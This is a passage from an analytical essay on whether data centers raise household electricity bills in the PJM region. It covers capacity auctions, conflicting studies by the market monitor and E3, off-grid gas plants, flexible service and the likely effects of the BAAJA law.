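Data centers do not explain most of the jump in energy prices, though. Monitoring Analytics found that 45 percent of the rise in real-time prices in the first half of the year came from penalty prices, which can apply when a power line is over its limit and no plant can relieve it. Fuel accounted for another 35 percent. The most serious violations happened mainly during a winter storm, and the monitor thinks PJM often triggered the penalties wrongly. Penalty prices can involve data centers too, since lines in Northern Virginia's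 Data Center Alley exceeded their limits for several hours on May 26, but such cases explain only a small part of the increase.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put more of the blame for capacity prices on PJM itself. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI data centers and sells its energy model to clients.

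Both explanations can be right, even about the same dollars. If PJM's forecast for the small region were 100 MW too high, either correcting the error or removing the data center would bring the price back to $30,000 and save the other customers $60 million. Adding up the amounts attributed to each cause would count the same money twice, as with the three data centers on one line.

### Why higher prices haven't brought enough new plants

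High capacity prices should eventually attract new supply, which would bring prices down. The latest auction cleared only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity, according to Power Magazine. PJM staff had proposed buying about 6,800 MW to cover an earlier shortfall. *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* cites a May report in which PJM said its current market can't secure enough supply, partly because it guarantees a price for only one year. A one-year guarantee gives little assurance to a company considering a plant that will run for 30 years.

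Customers are also paying for data centers that may never open. In January, the monitor said data centers had added $6.5 billion to the cost of the previous auction, including $6.2 billion for sites that didn't exist yet, according to Utility Dive. If the small region buys 1,100 MW for a data center that is then canceled, the other customers owe the full $99 million.

Monitoring Analytics wants to take data centers out of the main auction. Data centers would contract for their own generation, or PJM would buy capacity for them separately under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then be in nearly the same position as in the table's case where the data center brings a new plant. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that under PJM's current rules, technology companies can't keep their White House pledge to protect consumers, and that only a separate auction would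 let them keep it.

PJM has made little progress on this. It planned to start a special purchase of backup supplies on September 30 but postponed it after FERC approved only part of the plan and raised concerns about who would pay (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In November the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

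None of this depends on BAAJA's transmission rule. The Ratepayer Protection Floor might apply to some capacity costs if it forbids adding retail costs "tied to" a data center. But a commission would first have to decide how much of a regional price increase one data center caused.

### The evidence that more demand lowers rates

A new customer can also lower other customers' bills if it needs little new equipment, because it helps pay the grid's fixed costs. In the first example, the upgrade was cheap and the household saved almost 80 cents a month.

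Beer and colleagues at E3 make the best case for this. They reviewed 11 quantitative studies, interviewed four industry experts, and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the work and reviewed it before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own.

Their most direct evidence comes from E3's own studies. In Virginia, E3 found no past or present shift of costs to households or small businesses. It also studied Amazon data centers in four utilities' territories and found that the average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. For a utility with a million customers, that is a small benefit of $3.40 each.

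State comparisons support the same conclusion. Beer and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Bates White in which Texas and Virginia had the largest increases in electricity use and the smallest increases in rates. Rates rose most in states like California and New York, where use fell.

In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found a similar pattern when they compared states between 2019 and 2024. They estimated that prices were about 0.6 cents per kWh lower for each additional 10 percent growth in electricity use, which would save the example household about $62 a year. According to Beer and colleagues, the laboratory's most recent study again found no general link between growth and higher rates, except in PJM.

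These comparisons show only a correlation, as Beer and colleagues admit. Companies tend to build where power is cheap and plentiful, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. California's utilities have also spent heavily on preventing wildfires, which raised rates independently of slow growth. Data that end in 2024 also exclude the effect of PJM's first very high capacity price, which began in June 2025.

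Some of the evidence in the review is less favorable to the industry. A working paper from Georgia Tech found that, in the counties it studied, electricity rates rose slightly on average after the first data center arrived. E3's own analysis attributed about half of the increase between PJM's 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions to demand growth, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules, retiring plants and other factors.

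E3 and the market monitor disagree less than their headlines suggest. By "no subsidy," E3 means that data centers paid for the service they received. The monitor measures how data centers' demand changed the price everyone pays. In the small region, the data center paid its full $9 million without a subsidy, but the other customers still paid $60 million more.

Whether a data center raises or lowers its neighbors' bills depends heavily on whether the region has spare power plants as well as spare lines. Where it has both, new demand can lower those bills, especially under "and" pricing. In PJM at present, saving 80 cents a month on wires would offset only a small part of an increase of around $9 a month in capacity costs.

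### How data center owners may respond

BAAJA gives owners a new reason to leave the grid, as Cha and Kircher warned. Some were already doing so. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, September 2026) described a 7,600 MW gas-powered site that Amazon is developing off the grid in West Texas. Microsoft and Chevron are developing another, of about 2,000 MW, about 30 miles away. In all, developers have proposed about 90,000 MW of on-site gas plants, according to Evergreen Action.

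These sites would pay nothing toward the existing network. They could also raise other people's bills by pushing up the price of gas, which heats homes and fuels many of the grid's power plants. Rissman and Gimon (2026) make this argument in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, written for the think tank Energy Innovation. If developers built all 90,000 MW and ran the plants constantly, they would burn gas equal to roughly 18 percent of current US consumption. That is an upper limit, because companies will cancel many of the projects, and grid plants would burn some of the same gas if the data centers connected to the grid instead.

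Pomerantz wants governments to keep data centers on the grid by offering faster connections in exchange for terms that benefit other customers. That is probably right for gas bills everywhere, but for electricity bills it depends on the region. In the small region with tight supply, a data center that leaves stops contributing $9 million to the old lines but also removes $60 million of extra capacity costs. Other customers are better off without it, unless gas prices rise enough to cancel the gain. In a region with plenty of spare capacity, they lose the contribution with no offsetting savings.

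A developer who leaves PJM for a region with spare power plants and lines relieves PJM's customers and may help customers in the new region. Moving from Virginia to Ohio helps much less, because both states are in PJM's capacity market. The federal charge should make it harder for states to compete by excusing data centers from transmission costs. States could still offer discounts on other parts of the bill, and the charge may not apply in most of Texas or in places with publicly owned utilities.

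Interruptible service is the best response for other customers. In the small region, a data center that agrees to shut down during shortages doesn't need the expensive plant, so the capacity price stays at $30,000. The data center may also avoid a transmission upgrade. Energy Central, summarizing an earlier post by Borenstein, reports that many data centers already shift computing tasks between hours and locations to reduce their carbon emissions. Borenstein argued that utilities should charge them prices that reflect costs in real time, which would give them a reason to shift tasks to help the grid too.

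Martin and Peskoe recommended serving new data centers only if they commit to flexible operation, and the industry-funded E3 study also recommends flexibility. BAAJA's discount for non-firm transmission service, which EconoTimes reported, is a useful step. But a data center could accept interruptions when transmission lines are full and still expect power when generation is short. Unless PJM can count on it to shut down during those shortages too, PJM still has to buy capacity for it, and other customers' capacity price doesn't fall.

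### Whether the law speeds up data centers or power supply

The rest of BAAJA may affect bills more than its data center rules do, because it changes how fast companies can build. *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that opponents fear the law will accelerate the data center boom. They also expect it to speed up fossil fuel projects, and the law does make gas pipeline permits easier to get.

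Evergreen Action argues instead that data centers are turning to gas because the grid can't connect clean power fast enough. A transmission line can take up to 17 years to permit, compared with under three for a gas pipeline, so speeding up transmission helps wind and solar most. The group says the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year and built only about 300 in 2024. It also says the law makes data centers pay more than their costs. That fairly describes "and" pricing for transmission, but it leaves out capacity.

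The effect on household bills depends on whether supply or demand speeds up more. In the small region, a new 100 MW plant would save the other customers $60 million for each year sooner it opened. Another data center opening sooner, without a new plant, would raise their bills. Demand would rise first, because a data center takes less time to build than a long transmission line, even with quicker permits.

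That makes the opponents' worry more convincing for the next few years and Evergreen's argument more convincing for the 2030s. Rhodium's projected savings for 2035 are consistent with this, but they can't be used to predict an Ohio family's electricity bill in 2028. PJM has already held the auctions that set its capacity prices through May 2029, and FERC's new transmission charge is unlikely to lower anyone's bill before then.
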